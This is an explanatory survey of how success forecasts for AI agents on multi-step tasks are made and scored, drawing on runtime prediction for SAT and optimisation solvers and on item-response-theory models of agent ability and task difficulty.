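# Can AI agents forecast their own success on multi-step tasks before attempting them?

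## What a success forecast is and how it is scored

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a file editor or a web search, and reading the results. A success forecast is an estimate, made before the agent starts, of the probability that it will complete the task. Researchers have begun to study these forecasts because some tasks take hours, and a failed attempt still uses time and computing power.

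Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. A software engineer wants a coding agent to fix an error in an authentication service. Before the agent edits anything, a second agent built on the same model reads the bug report and the code, and estimates a 72% chance that the fix will succeed. The estimate rises to 78% during the work and to 92% once the patch is complete, but the patch fails. This one failure is little evidence about the quality of the 72% forecast, because if such forecasts are sound, 28 in 100 of the tasks should still fail. Judging forecasts therefore requires many tasks and a few standard scores.

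### What the forecast is about

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, treat an agent as a model plus a scaffold, the surrounding software that supplies tools and instructions. In a test by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), reported in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, the coding model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of 500 tasks in one scaffold and 34.9% of the same tasks in another. A forecast for Devstral-2 would therefore be hard to interpret if it didn't name the scaffold.

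A task consists of an instruction, an environment to work in and a check on the result. The 500 tasks in that experiment make up SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from Python software projects, where automated tests determine whether the agent's change counts as a fix. Success means passing the check, so a forecaster has to predict whether the agent will pass the tests, even when the tests are flawed. Ge and colleagues point out that tests sometimes require behaviour that the problem statement never mentions, and sometimes accept incomplete work.

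The forecast itself is a conditional probability:

P(the agent succeeds on the task | information available)

A forecaster has more information as the work proceeds. Before the run, the forecaster in Kaddour and colleagues' experiments has only the bug report and read-only access to the code, and it cannot execute anything. During the run it also has the record of the agent's steps so far, and afterwards it has the finished patch. By then the outcome is fixed, so the estimate is a review of completed work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) call estimates made before and after an attempt "in-advance" and "after-the-fact" confidence. Only an in-advance estimate can save all the work of an attempt.

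A success forecast must be made before the model attempts the task. For short programming problems, Barkan and colleagues therefore set the models' reasoning budget to zero, because a model could otherwise work out the entire solution in its hidden reasoning before giving a number.

A self-forecast comes from the same model that does the task. A statistical model fitted to past results can also make forecasts, sometimes from information that the agent never has, such as the reference fix for a bug (the "gold patch"). Both kinds of forecast can be scored in the same way.

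### Success is itself a probability

The same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on every task in SWE-bench Verified. One agent, the open coding model DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% all five times. The difference, 37.4% of tasks, is the share on which five attempts would typically produce both passes and failures.

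Results on other benchmarks also vary between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one mid-range agent five times on each of 32 test scenarios. The agent passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others. Setting the model's temperature to 0, so that it should always pick the most probable next token, does not remove the variation. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two runs of one model at temperature 0 on 980 web-development tasks, and 113 tasks passed in one run but failed in the other. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the remaining randomness partly to floating-point arithmetic and to the way servers batch requests. They also found that two runs of the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their text, after which small differences grow into different strategies.

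Each task has some underlying probability of success, q, for a given agent, and a good forecast should be close to q. A single run gives little information about q. If q is 0.9, a benchmark that records one attempt per task would usually show the task as solved. Even with r attempts, the chance of seeing both a pass and a failure is 1 − 0.9^r − 0.1^r, which is 41% for five attempts and 65% for ten.

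### Four scores and a worked example

Let p be the forecast for a task and y its outcome, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, over N tasks.

**Discrimination** is the ability to rank successes above failures. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half:

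AUROC = (correctly ranked pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (successes × failures)

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

**Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: tasks with a forecast of 70% should succeed about 70% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the forecasts into bins, commonly ten of equal width, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the tasks:

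ECE = Σ (tasks in bin / N) × |mean forecast in bin − success rate in bin|

**Overconfidence** is the amount by which the mean forecast exceeds the actual success rate. The success rate over a whole set of tasks is the set's base rate.

**The Brier score** is the mean squared error of the forecasts, so lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

The table applies all four to three invented forecasters on eight invented tasks, of which the agent completes four.

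| Task | Outcome | Overconfident | Constant | Two-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | success | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | success | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | success | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | failure | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 6 | failure | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | failure | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 8 | failure | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
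| ECE | | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Overconfidence | | +0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Brier score | | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The overconfident forecaster ranks perfectly. Every success has a higher forecast than every failure, so all 16 pairs are right. As probabilities, though, its numbers are poor: the mean forecast is 0.90 and the success rate 0.50. The four forecasts between 0.9 and 1 average 0.95 where every task succeeded, a gap of 0.05, and the four between 0.8 and 0.9 average 0.85 where every task failed, a gap of 0.85. Half of each gives an ECE of 0.45. (The ECE exceeds the overconfidence because the forecasts in the top bin are slightly too low, and absolute gaps cannot cancel.)

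The constant forecaster gives every task the base rate. It is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing among tasks, because all 16 pairs of a successful and a failed task tie. The two-level forecaster gives four tasks a 0.75 chance of success, and three of them succeed. It gives the other four a 0.25 chance, and one succeeds. It is wrong on tasks 4 and 5 but still has the best Brier score of the three forecasters.

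Anyone with a record of past outcomes can correct the overconfident forecaster by mapping its high numbers onto lower ones, which leaves their order and the AUROC unchanged. Rescaling can't improve the constant forecaster's discrimination, because it gives every task the same number. Poor discrimination is therefore the more serious defect, although a user weighing the chance of success against a price also needs accurate probabilities.

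A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting the true chance of success. If that chance is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest at p = q. When q is 0.5, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.41 on average and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. But the score also depends heavily on the base rate. Hathidara (2026) warns in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* that a constant forecast at the base rate has an expected calibration error (ECE) near zero and a Brier score of base rate × (1 − base rate). In one of Hathidara's test environments, only 5.7% of the agent's recorded steps belonged to successful attempts, so that constant forecast would score about 0.05, which looks excellent even though the forecast does not distinguish successes from failures.

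All these scores are also noisy on small samples. Kaddour and colleagues report one AUROC of 0.62 on 100 tasks, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.75.

### Between tasks and within a task

When an agent attempts each task several times, a forecast can predict both which tasks the agent will complete (between-task prediction) and which of its attempts at a single task will succeed (within-task prediction).

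*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with two issues from Django, a Python web framework. One agent attempted each issue ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose the forecast is 0.9 for every attempt at the easy issue and 0.1 for every attempt at the hard one. The ten successes and ten failures form 100 success-failure pairs. The forecast ranks 81 pairs correctly, with the success on the easy issue and the failure on the hard one, and ranks one pair wrongly, with the reverse. The other 18 pairs compare two attempts at the same issue, so they tie and count half. The AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90 overall, but 0.50 within each issue.

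The same holds for any forecast that depends on the task alone. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) explains that such a forecast is constant across attempts at one task, so every within-task pair ties and the within-task AUROC must be one half. A forecast made before the run is therefore almost by definition a between-task forecast. A self-forecast sampled afresh before each attempt may vary slightly, but the attempt has not yet produced anything that this variation could track.

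This limits how well any forecast made before the run can score. On the twenty Django runs, no forecast from the task alone can beat 0.90, even one that gives the correct probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Results from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give a rough idea of the limit on tau2-bench, a benchmark of tool use in areas such as retail and telecoms. They scored each run by the same agent's record on its other attempts at the same task, and the median AUROC over 18 combinations of domain, model and configuration was 0.855. Using the complete record, which includes the run being predicted, raised the median to 0.954. The first figure is based on few attempts per task, and the second is inflated because the record includes the outcome being predicted, so the real limit probably lies between them.

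It also means that a high AUROC over many tasks is weak evidence that a monitor can recognise a run going wrong. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues write the overall score as a weighted average:

AUROC (all pairs) = w × AUROC (within task) + (1 − w) × AUROC (between tasks)

Here w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. In the Django example, w is 0.18. For one agent with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, w was about 0.0007, so within-task skill hardly affects the score.

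### AUROC pooled over many agents

Many studies pool the results of several agents into one AUROC. The score then compares successes by one agent with failures by another, and a strong agent gets higher forecasts than a weak one whatever the task. If two agents attempt the same tasks, one solving 80% and the other 20%, and every forecast is 0.8 for the strong agent and 0.2 for the weak one, the pooled AUROC is 0.80. Each agent's own AUROC is only 0.50, because its forecast is the same for every task.

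Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, derive the general result from item response theory, a method from educational testing that predicts success from a test-taker's ability θ minus an item's difficulty β. For a success by agent a on task t and a failure by agent a′ on task t′:

AUROC = P(θₐ − βₜ > θₐ′ − βₜ′)

If a predictor assigns every task the same difficulty, the β terms cancel and the AUROC becomes P(θₐ > θₐ′), the probability that the successful agent is the more able one. On results from 497 agents and 5,230 tasks, this predictor scored 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the score to 0.806, even though this predictor cannot distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. Ge and colleagues report a similar floor on four coding benchmarks, with scores between 0.66 and 0.73 for a baseline that uses only each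 agent's average success rate. A pooled AUROC of 0.75 is a modest gain over that floor, although the same score for a single agent would be well above chance.

The inflation has no fixed correction because it depends on how much the agents differ. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) studied seven recent models on SWE-bench Verified. Predicting success only from which model ran gave a pooled AUROC of 0.57, but 0.72 when comparing only runs by different models on the same issue. It is safer to score each agent separately. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 15 combinations of model and benchmark, then averages the results, so readers can compare the average with 0.5.

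### Four views

Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether success is predictable. Ge and colleagues hold that measurable features of a task, such as its description and the code around it, predict which agents will complete it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can estimate a model's chance of success from its internal activations before it produces any output. Barkan and colleagues and Kaddour and colleagues both find that the probabilities models state are too optimistic to take at face value. Li and colleagues argue that agents change direction so often during long tasks that early signals are poor predictors of how a run will end.

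## How solver research learned to predict which problems are hard

Research on combinatorial solvers has the longest record of using measurable features of a task to predict success. These programs search an enormous set of possible answers for one that meets every constraint, such as a timetable without clashes. A solver that searches exhaustively would eventually reach a correct answer, so it fails mainly by running out of time. Researchers have therefore mostly forecast running times, which they can compare with a time limit to predict whether the solver will succeed.

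### Why the worst case says little about a given problem

Theorists usually measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the running time grows with input size, taking the hardest input of each size. By that standard, many everyday planning problems look impossible to solve in practice. They are NP-complete, which means roughly that a proposed answer is quick to check but may be very slow to find. In *Understanding the Empirical Hardness of NP-Complete Problems*, a survey of their own research, Leyton-Brown, Hoos and colleagues note that all the algorithms then known for these problems take exponential time in the worst case. If each extra variable doubled the time, no computer could finish a problem with 300 variables.

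Yet engineers use solvers to check hardware and software designs with hundreds of thousands of variables, often in seconds. The same solvers can get stuck on hand-made problems with only a few hundred. Both results are consistent with the theory, because a worst-case bound describes only the hardest input of each size and can't be used to tell whether a particular problem is hard. Leyton-Brown and colleagues use statistics to answer that question, because they consider a formal analysis hopeless for modern solvers, which are very complex and sometimes available only as compiled code.

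### The first useful feature

Much of this work concerns Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a logical formula true. A small example with three variables is:

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (a or not b or c)

Each bracket is a clause, and every clause must hold. The first clause fails only when all three variables are false, so it excludes one of the eight possible assignments. Each of the other two clauses excludes a different one. Five assignments remain, including the one in which every variable is true, so the formula is satisfiable. Adding the other five possible clauses on these variables would exclude the remaining assignments and make the formula unsatisfiable.

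In random 3-SAT, a generator draws c clauses over v variables. Each clause contains three variables chosen at random, and a coin toss decides whether to negate each one. A clause excludes one eighth of all assignments, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is:

2^v × (7/8)^c

This number drops below 1 when the ratio c/v passes about 5.19, and beyond that point most formulas must be unsatisfiable. Most formulas are already unsatisfiable at somewhat lower ratios, where a few formulas with very many solutions keep the average above 1. In the early 1990s researchers found that the share of satisfiable formulas falls steeply around a ratio of 4.26, where it is about one half, and that solvers take longest at this same ratio. Solutions are usually easy to find when there are fewer clauses, and contradictions tend to appear early in the search when there are more.

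Anyone can compute the ratio by counting, and it predicts average difficulty for many different solvers. But individual formulas can be much harder or easier than average. When Leyton-Brown and colleagues ran march_hi, one of the best solvers for random formulas, on random formulas with 400 variables, running times at the peak differed by a factor of more than 100. Formulas from real applications are not random, so one ratio was unlikely to be enough to predict their difficulty.

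### Building an empirical hardness model

In 2002, Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and Shoham's *Learning the Empirical Hardness of Optimization Problems* proposed a general method for predicting a solver's running time on a problem instance from many features of that instance. The method produces a statistical model called an empirical hardness model. They tested it on combinatorial auctions, in which people bid on bundles of goods and the auctioneer must find the set of compatible bids that brings in the most money.

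1. **Choose the instances.** They used nine generators of artificial auctions and sampled the settings of each at random. Everyone already knew that bigger auctions are harder, so they held the size fixed, at 1,000 bids and 256 goods in the main data set of 4,500 auctions. They did not count a bid if another bid asked for no more goods and offered at least as much money, since a solver can discard such bids at once.

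2. **Compute features.** They allowed only features that a program can compute in polynomial time without knowing which generator produced the auction. Of 35 candidates they kept 25. Many describe a graph in which each bid is a node and an edge joins any two bids that want the same item. Others come from a relaxed version of the problem, in which the auctioneer may accept fractions of bids. This version is quick to solve, and the distance of its solution from whole numbers indicates how much work remains.

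3. **Run the solver.** They ran CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program, on every auction. Running times ranged from 0.01 seconds to 22 hours, and data collection took about three years of processor time.

4. **Fit a function.** They fitted a weighted sum of the features to the logarithm of the running time. Without the logarithm, the fit would depend almost entirely on the slowest instances, and an error of a minute would count the same for a one-second problem as for a ten-hour one.

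5. **Test on new instances.** They fitted the model on 80% of the auctions and measured its errors on the other 20%.

The weighted sum predicted the running time within a factor of ten for 93% of the test auctions. Its mean absolute error was 0.40 on the base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 2.5. Adding the products of all pairs of features reduced the error to 0.18, a factor of about 1.5.

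Part of this accuracy may have come from inferring each auction's generator from its features, since some generators produced only easy auctions and others nearly always produced hard ones. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks can inflate a pooled AUROC for agents in the same way.

Random 3-SAT allows a stricter test because one generator can produce all the instances with the same size and the same ratio of clauses to variables. The survey by Leyton-Brown and colleagues reports accuracy as the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the base-10 logarithm of running time, so a model that is always wrong by a factor of ten scores 1. Their model scored 0.31 when the ratio varied and 0.56 when they fixed it at 4.26. The latter is an error of about a factor of 3.6, on formulas whose running times differ by a factor of more than 100. The features therefore carry information about individual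 instances as well as about the generator.

The most useful features on the fixed-ratio formulas came from short trial runs, or probes. A local search program starts from some assignment and flips variables one at a time to satisfy more clauses. The average number of clauses it satisfies in a short run predicted how long march_hi would take, even though march_hi searches in a completely different way. In the auctions, the structure of the bid graph mattered most, especially the density of conflicts between bids, and the prices mattered little.

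### How accurate the models became

In *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2012) ran a much larger test, comparing six kinds of statistical model on 11 solvers and 35 sets of instances. They assembled 138 features for SAT, 121 for mixed integer programming (optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers) and 64 for the travelling salesperson problem (finding the shortest tour through a set of cities).

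Random forests did best overall. A regression tree sorts instances into groups by testing their features, such as whether the ratio of clauses to variables exceeds some value. For each instance, it predicts the average logarithm of the running time in its group. A random forest averages the predictions of many such trees, each grown with some randomness. Random forests suit mixed collections because the trees can treat different kinds of instance separately.

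On a mix of formulas from SAT competitions, the running times of the solver Minisat varied by almost six orders of magnitude, and the random forest had an RMSE of 0.47, which corresponds to a factor of just under 3. The table gives other results with the full set of features, and its last column gives the average time to compute those features.

| Solver and instances | Mean running time | RMSE | As a factor | Feature time |
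|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minisat, software verification | 0.89 s | 0.08 | 1.2 | 59 s |
| Minisat, hardware verification | 834 s | 0.19 | 1.5 | 136 s |
| CPLEX, wildlife conservation planning | 364 s | 0.02 | 1.05 | 20 s |
| CPLEX, mixed public collection | 719 s | 0.64 | 4.4 | 23 s |
| Gurobi, mixed public collection | 992 s | 1.17 | 15 | 23 s |
| Concorde, random city maps | 490 s | 0.45 | 2.8 | 49 s |

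The models also worked for solver settings that were not in their training data. CPLEX has 76 adjustable parameters, which give about 10^47 combinations even after coarse rounding. Hutter and colleagues treated the settings as extra inputs beside the instance features and trained on 10,000 runs. For new settings on new instances, the random forest's RMSE was between 0.09 and 0.55, depending on the solver and the instance set. A few hundred training runs were enough for most models to reach correlations of 0.9 or more between predicted and actual times. On one machine, 150 runs with a five-minute limit take at most 12.5 hours.

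A predicted running time becomes a success forecast once there is a deadline. If the errors are roughly normal on the logarithmic scale with standard deviation σ, then:

P(solved in time) = Φ((log₁₀ of the limit − log₁₀ of the predicted time) / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a limit of one hour and σ = 0.47, a predicted time of ten minutes gives a 95% chance of success, a predicted hour gives 50% and two predicted hours give 26%. Some researchers have also forecast success directly. Hutter and colleagues describe how Howe and coauthors predicted both an automated planner's running time and its probability of success, then tried planners in order of success probability divided by expected time.

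### SATzilla and the choice of solver

Runtime prediction became best known as a way to choose between solvers. In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice named this the algorithm selection problem, and Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and colleagues, in *A Portfolio Approach to Algorithm Selection*, observe that a problem rarely has a single best algorithm. For example, Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011), in *SATzilla*, compared seven SAT solvers on formulas that at least one of them could solve within 20 minutes. March_dl04 solved 85% of the random formulas but only 42% of the industrial ones, while Eureka solved 40% of the random formulas and 84% of the industrial ones.

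SATzilla chooses among such solvers separately for each formula. It first runs one or two solvers for a few seconds, in case the formula is easy. Running March_dl04 for five seconds solved 47.8% of the collection of random formulas. If the formula is still unsolved, SATzilla spends up to 60 seconds computing 48 features of it, and an empirical hardness model for each solver uses them to predict that solver's running time. SATzilla then runs the solver with the shortest predicted time. If the features take too long to compute, it uses a backup solver that did well on such formulas in the past, and if the chosen solver crashes, it tries the next best.

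Versions of SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition. Hutter and colleagues report that the regression method behind them predicted running times only to within about an order of magnitude, but this was enough because the differences between solvers were usually larger. The designers later stopped predicting running times and trained a classifier to choose the solver directly, with larger penalties for worse mistakes. That version placed first in three of the four categories it entered in 2012. A forecast therefore only needs to be accurate enough to get the decision right, and the accuracy required depends on how much the options differ.

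### Predicting the answer before solving

Satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas are hard for different reasons. A solver can stop as soon as it finds one solution to a satisfiable formula, but it has to rule out the whole search tree to show that a formula is unsatisfiable. Leyton-Brown and colleagues found that on random 3-SAT a single feature predicted running time well once they knew whether the formula was satisfiable. For satisfiable formulas, the feature was the progress of a short local search, and for unsatisfiable ones it was an estimate of the size of the search tree.

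Nobody knows the answer in advance, of course. Hierarchical hardness models deal with this by predicting it. As Xu and colleagues describe them, a classifier first estimates from the features the probability that the formula is satisfiable. Two separate models, one trained on satisfiable formulas and the other on unsatisfiable ones, then predict the logarithm of the running time, and the final forecast is a weighted average:

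forecast = w × (satisfiable model) + (1 − w) × (unsatisfiable model)

The weight w depends on the features and the classifier's estimate, and training fits this dependence to minimise the squared error of the final forecast. Using only the model that matches the classifier's guess would be riskier, because if the guess is wrong, that model's forecast can be far off.

The classifier worked better than its designers expected. On random 3-SAT with varying ratios, guessing "satisfiable" whenever the ratio is below 4.26 is right 96% of the time, and the classifier reached 98%. At a fixed ratio of 4.26, where a guess would be right half the time, it reached 86%. Leyton-Brown and colleagues then trained a two-question decision tree on 100-variable formulas, which take milliseconds to solve. Its accuracy stayed above 65% on formulas with up to 600 variables, which take about a day. So a quick calculation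 can give partial information about an answer that takes far longer to compute. The classifier helped less with predicting running times, where the researchers describe the improvement as relatively modest.

### Where prediction breaks down

**Changed instances.** A model's accuracy is specific to one solver and one kind of instance. In the table above, the error for CPLEX is a factor of 1.05 on one collection and 4.4 on another. Unusual instances can also produce absurd forecasts. On the mixed public collection, a form of linear regression made a few extreme predictions that raised its RMSE for CPLEX to 270 million. Random forests avoid this because they average running times from the training data, but for the same reason they can't predict a time longer than any in that data.

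Theory gives the same warning. Gupta and Roughgarden (2015), in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, treat the choice of an algorithm as a statistical learning problem. The number of sample instances that is enough to choose well is:

m = k × (H/ε)² × (d + ln(1/δ))

Here H is the largest possible cost of a run, ε the tolerated error, δ the tolerated chance of failure and k a constant. The number d measures the complexity of the set of algorithms and is below 3 for a choice among seven solvers. Halving the tolerated error quadruples the number of samples needed. The guarantee covers only future instances from the same distribution as the samples, so it no longer holds if users bring different problems.

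**Feature computation time.** Minisat solved the software verification formulas in 0.89 seconds on average, while computing all the features took 59 seconds. Even a subset of quick-to-compute features took 4.9 seconds. A forecast that takes longer than the attempt is useless for deciding whether to try, although it may still help researchers understand why some instances are hard. SATzilla avoids most of this waste by running a solver briefly before computing any features.

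**Timeouts.** Researchers stop solver runs at a time limit. A run stopped after an hour shows only that the instance needs more than an hour. Counting it as one hour makes hard instances look easier than they are, and leaving it out removes the hardest instances from the training data. Xu and colleagues use a method from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that estimates lifespans when some of the people in a study are still alive. They fit a model, use it to estimate how long each stopped run would have taken given that it exceeded the limit, refit the model with these estimates, and repeat until the estimates settle. Both simpler treatments did significantly worse in their earlier experiments.

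Published accuracy figures can still overstate how well models predict. In their main results, Hutter and colleagues count runs stopped at the time limit as having taken exactly that long, so a model gets full credit for predicting the one-hour limit on an instance that might need a week. Xu and colleagues dropped every formula that none of their seven solvers could finish in 20 minutes, about 32% of their collection, so their models were never tested on the problems where a warning would have saved the most time.

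**Heavy tails.** Many solvers make random choices, for example about which variable to try next, so the same solver can take very different times on the same instance. In the late 1990s Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and their coauthors showed that these times often have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of a very long run shrinks only slowly:

P(running time > t) ≈ C × t^(−α)

This distribution has no finite mean if α is 1 or less, as it was for some of the problems they studied. The average running time then keeps rising as researchers add runs, because sooner or later one run is enormously long. Such runs usually result from a bad early choice that commits the solver to a huge region with no solution.

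The remedy is to stop a slow run and start again with new random choices. Suppose a run takes 10 seconds with probability 0.3 and 10,000 seconds otherwise. Letting every run finish takes 7,003 seconds on average, while restarting every 10 seconds until a run finishes takes 10/0.3, or about 33 seconds. In 1993 Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved that if the distribution of running times is known, restarting after a well-chosen fixed time is the best possible strategy. For an unknown distribution, they gave a sequence of time limits (1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on) whose expected total time is within a logarithmic factor of the best.

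Restarts make a solver's total time vary less, but they make it harder to forecast that time from early in a run. Haim and Walsh (2009), in *Online Estimation of SAT Solving Runtime*, predicted MiniSat's remaining work by watching the start of its search. Each restart begins a new search tree, and the solver keeps adding learned clauses, so the problem changes during the run. Without restarts, satisfiable formulas were harder to predict than unsatisfiable ones, because the search can end abruptly when it finds a solution.

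Haim and Walsh also used their forecasts to choose between two versions of the solver. On satisfiable hardware verification problems, this cut the total search effort by 17% compared with choosing at random, while always choosing the better version would have cut it by 67%. On unsatisfiable ones, it raised the total by 3%.

### What made it work, and what an agent shares

Runtime prediction succeeded when the algorithm stayed fixed, researchers could easily collect many labelled runs, new instances resembled old ones, and computing an instance's features took far less time than solving it. AI agents only partly meet these conditions.

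A particular model in a particular scaffold can be treated as a fixed algorithm even though its runs vary, since many solvers are random too. But developers often replace models and change scaffolds, and a new scaffold alone can change the success rate greatly, as it did for Devstral-2. The work on solver settings suggests a partial solution: include a description of the agent, as well as the task, in the predictor's inputs. An agent is harder to describe than a solver, because a solver's settings form a short list of known values and a language model has no such list.

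Automated tests can label an agent's runs on coding tasks without human help, but each label requires a full attempt. Each label is also a single noisy pass or failure, which gives less information about difficulty than a solver's running time. A correctly built SAT solver does not return a wrong answer, so predicting its running time is enough to predict its success. But an agent can finish quickly and be wrong, and a forecast of its token use would not predict that failure.

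A benchmark's tasks stay the same, so a forecaster tested on other tasks from that benchmark has the stable distribution that the theory requires. In everyday use the distribution changes, because users move to new projects and are likely to give agents harder tasks as the agents improve.

Agents most easily meet the condition that features be quick to compute. Reading a bug report and measuring the code around it takes little time compared with an attempt that lasts hours, although features of software tasks are less exact than a count of clauses. Short trial runs are harder to carry over, because the obvious equivalent for an agent is the first few steps of the attempt itself, and a forecast that uses those steps is made after the work has started.

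## The case for predicting success from features of the task

Some researchers argue that an outsider can model an agent's success the way researchers model the running times of solvers. The forecaster takes a record of which agents completed which tasks and fits a statistical model that links those results to properties of the tasks. Because the forecaster doesn't ask the agent anything, the agent's overestimates of its own ability can't bias the forecast. The method works even when a company keeps its model's internals secret, because it doesn't use them. It can also use one agent's results to predict another's, if the same tasks are hard for both.

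Different agents largely find the same tasks hard. Ge and colleagues hid the results of some agents on SWE-bench Verified and forecast each hidden result as the share of the other agents that had solved the same task. This forecast ignores which agent is running, yet its AUROC was 0.85. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of work in a computer terminal, it was 0.84. It is harder to measure a task's difficulty before any agent has tried it.

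### Ability minus difficulty

The simplest version of item response theory (IRT), called the Rasch model, turns the difference between an agent's ability θ and a task's difficulty β into a probability:

P(success) = σ(θ − β) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

The function σ is called the sigmoid. The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one point higher, 88% when it is two points higher and 27% when it is one point lower. A program estimates θ and β by searching for the values that best fit a table of passes and failures.

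In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) fitted this model to eleven current agents, each of which made four attempts at 250 tasks of finding and repairing security flaws in real software. On the task of median difficulty, the fitted model gives a 77% chance of success to the four strongest agents, which include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 61% to a middle group, and 42% to the five weakest. These three figures determine the gaps between the groups on every other task. The strongest group is 0.76 points above the middle one and 1.53 above the weakest, so on a task where the strongest group succeeds 50% of the time, the middle group should succeed 32% of the time and the weakest 18%.

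If each agent has a single ability score, two agents with the same score must have the same chance of success on any given task. The results are some evidence against this assumption. The average pass rates of the four strongest agents are within three percentage points of each other, but each of the four leads in at least one of ten classes of security weakness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Some of these differences are due to chance, because each agent had only four attempts per task and the smallest class has 17 tasks. Still, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues recommend reporting results for each class instead of a single number.

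### Predicting the difficulty of a new task

Ordinary IRT can't make a forecast for a task that no agent has attempted, because there are no results from which to estimate β. Ge and colleagues solve this problem in much the same way as the builders of empirical hardness models. They first fit abilities and difficulties to past results. Then they hold the difficulties fixed and fit a weighted sum of task features to them:

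predicted β = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + b

For a new task, they compute the features, predict β and put it into the IRT formula with the agent's known ability.

Most of the features Ge and colleagues used are ratings by a language model. Claude Opus 4.6 reads each task and scores it on fixed scales, such as how much specialised knowledge it requires, how precisely the report describes the error and how complex the code change is. GPT-5.4 explores the repository with about 8 to 15 commands, without trying to fix anything, and rates things like the size of the code and how many files the fix will probably involve. The standard set has 15 ratings. Ge and colleagues also tried embeddings, which are long lists of numbers taken from inside an open model after it reads the task and the reference solution.

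They divide the agent's ability into one score for the model and one for the scaffold:

P(success) = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β)

Benchmarks rarely test the same combination of model and scaffold, but they often share one or the other, so this formula can place all their results on one scale. On that scale, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 3.33 and the scaffold mini-SWE-agent scores −0.46. The average task difficulty is −0.87 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.41 for SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. It is 2.91 for GSO, in which agents must make programs run faster. The formula therefore gives Claude Opus 4.6 in mini-SWE-agent a 98% chance of solving a task of average difficulty on SWE-bench Verified, 92% on SWE-bench Pro and 49% on GSO. For GPT-4o, an older model that scores −2.71, the chances in the same scaffold are 9%, 3% and 0.2%.

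Adding a model's score to a scaffold's score predicts success well for new pairings of the two. When Ge and colleagues held out agents whose model and scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.92 on Terminal-Bench. The forecasts could use other agents' results to estimate each task's difficulty, so these figures apply to tasks whose difficulty is already known. The scores of individual scaffolds are less reliable, because 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once.

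A completely new model has no score until developers run it on some tasks. Running all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average, but a good estimate of ability needs far fewer. For new pairings, the sum of the two scores was off by 0.79 points on average before any testing, enough to turn a true chance of 50% into a forecast of 69% or 31%. Testing reached the same accuracy after about ten randomly chosen tasks.

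The main experiment concerns new tasks. Ge and colleagues hid a random fifth of a benchmark's tasks, forecast every agent's result on them, and repeated this until each task had been in the hidden part. Using ratings and embeddings together, they reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.84 on the four benchmarks, above the floor of 0.66 to 0.73 set by the agents' average success rates. In a further comparison they used ratings alone and added one source of information at a time:

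| Information used | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average only (baseline) | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Problem statement | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| + repository | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| + tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| + reference solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |
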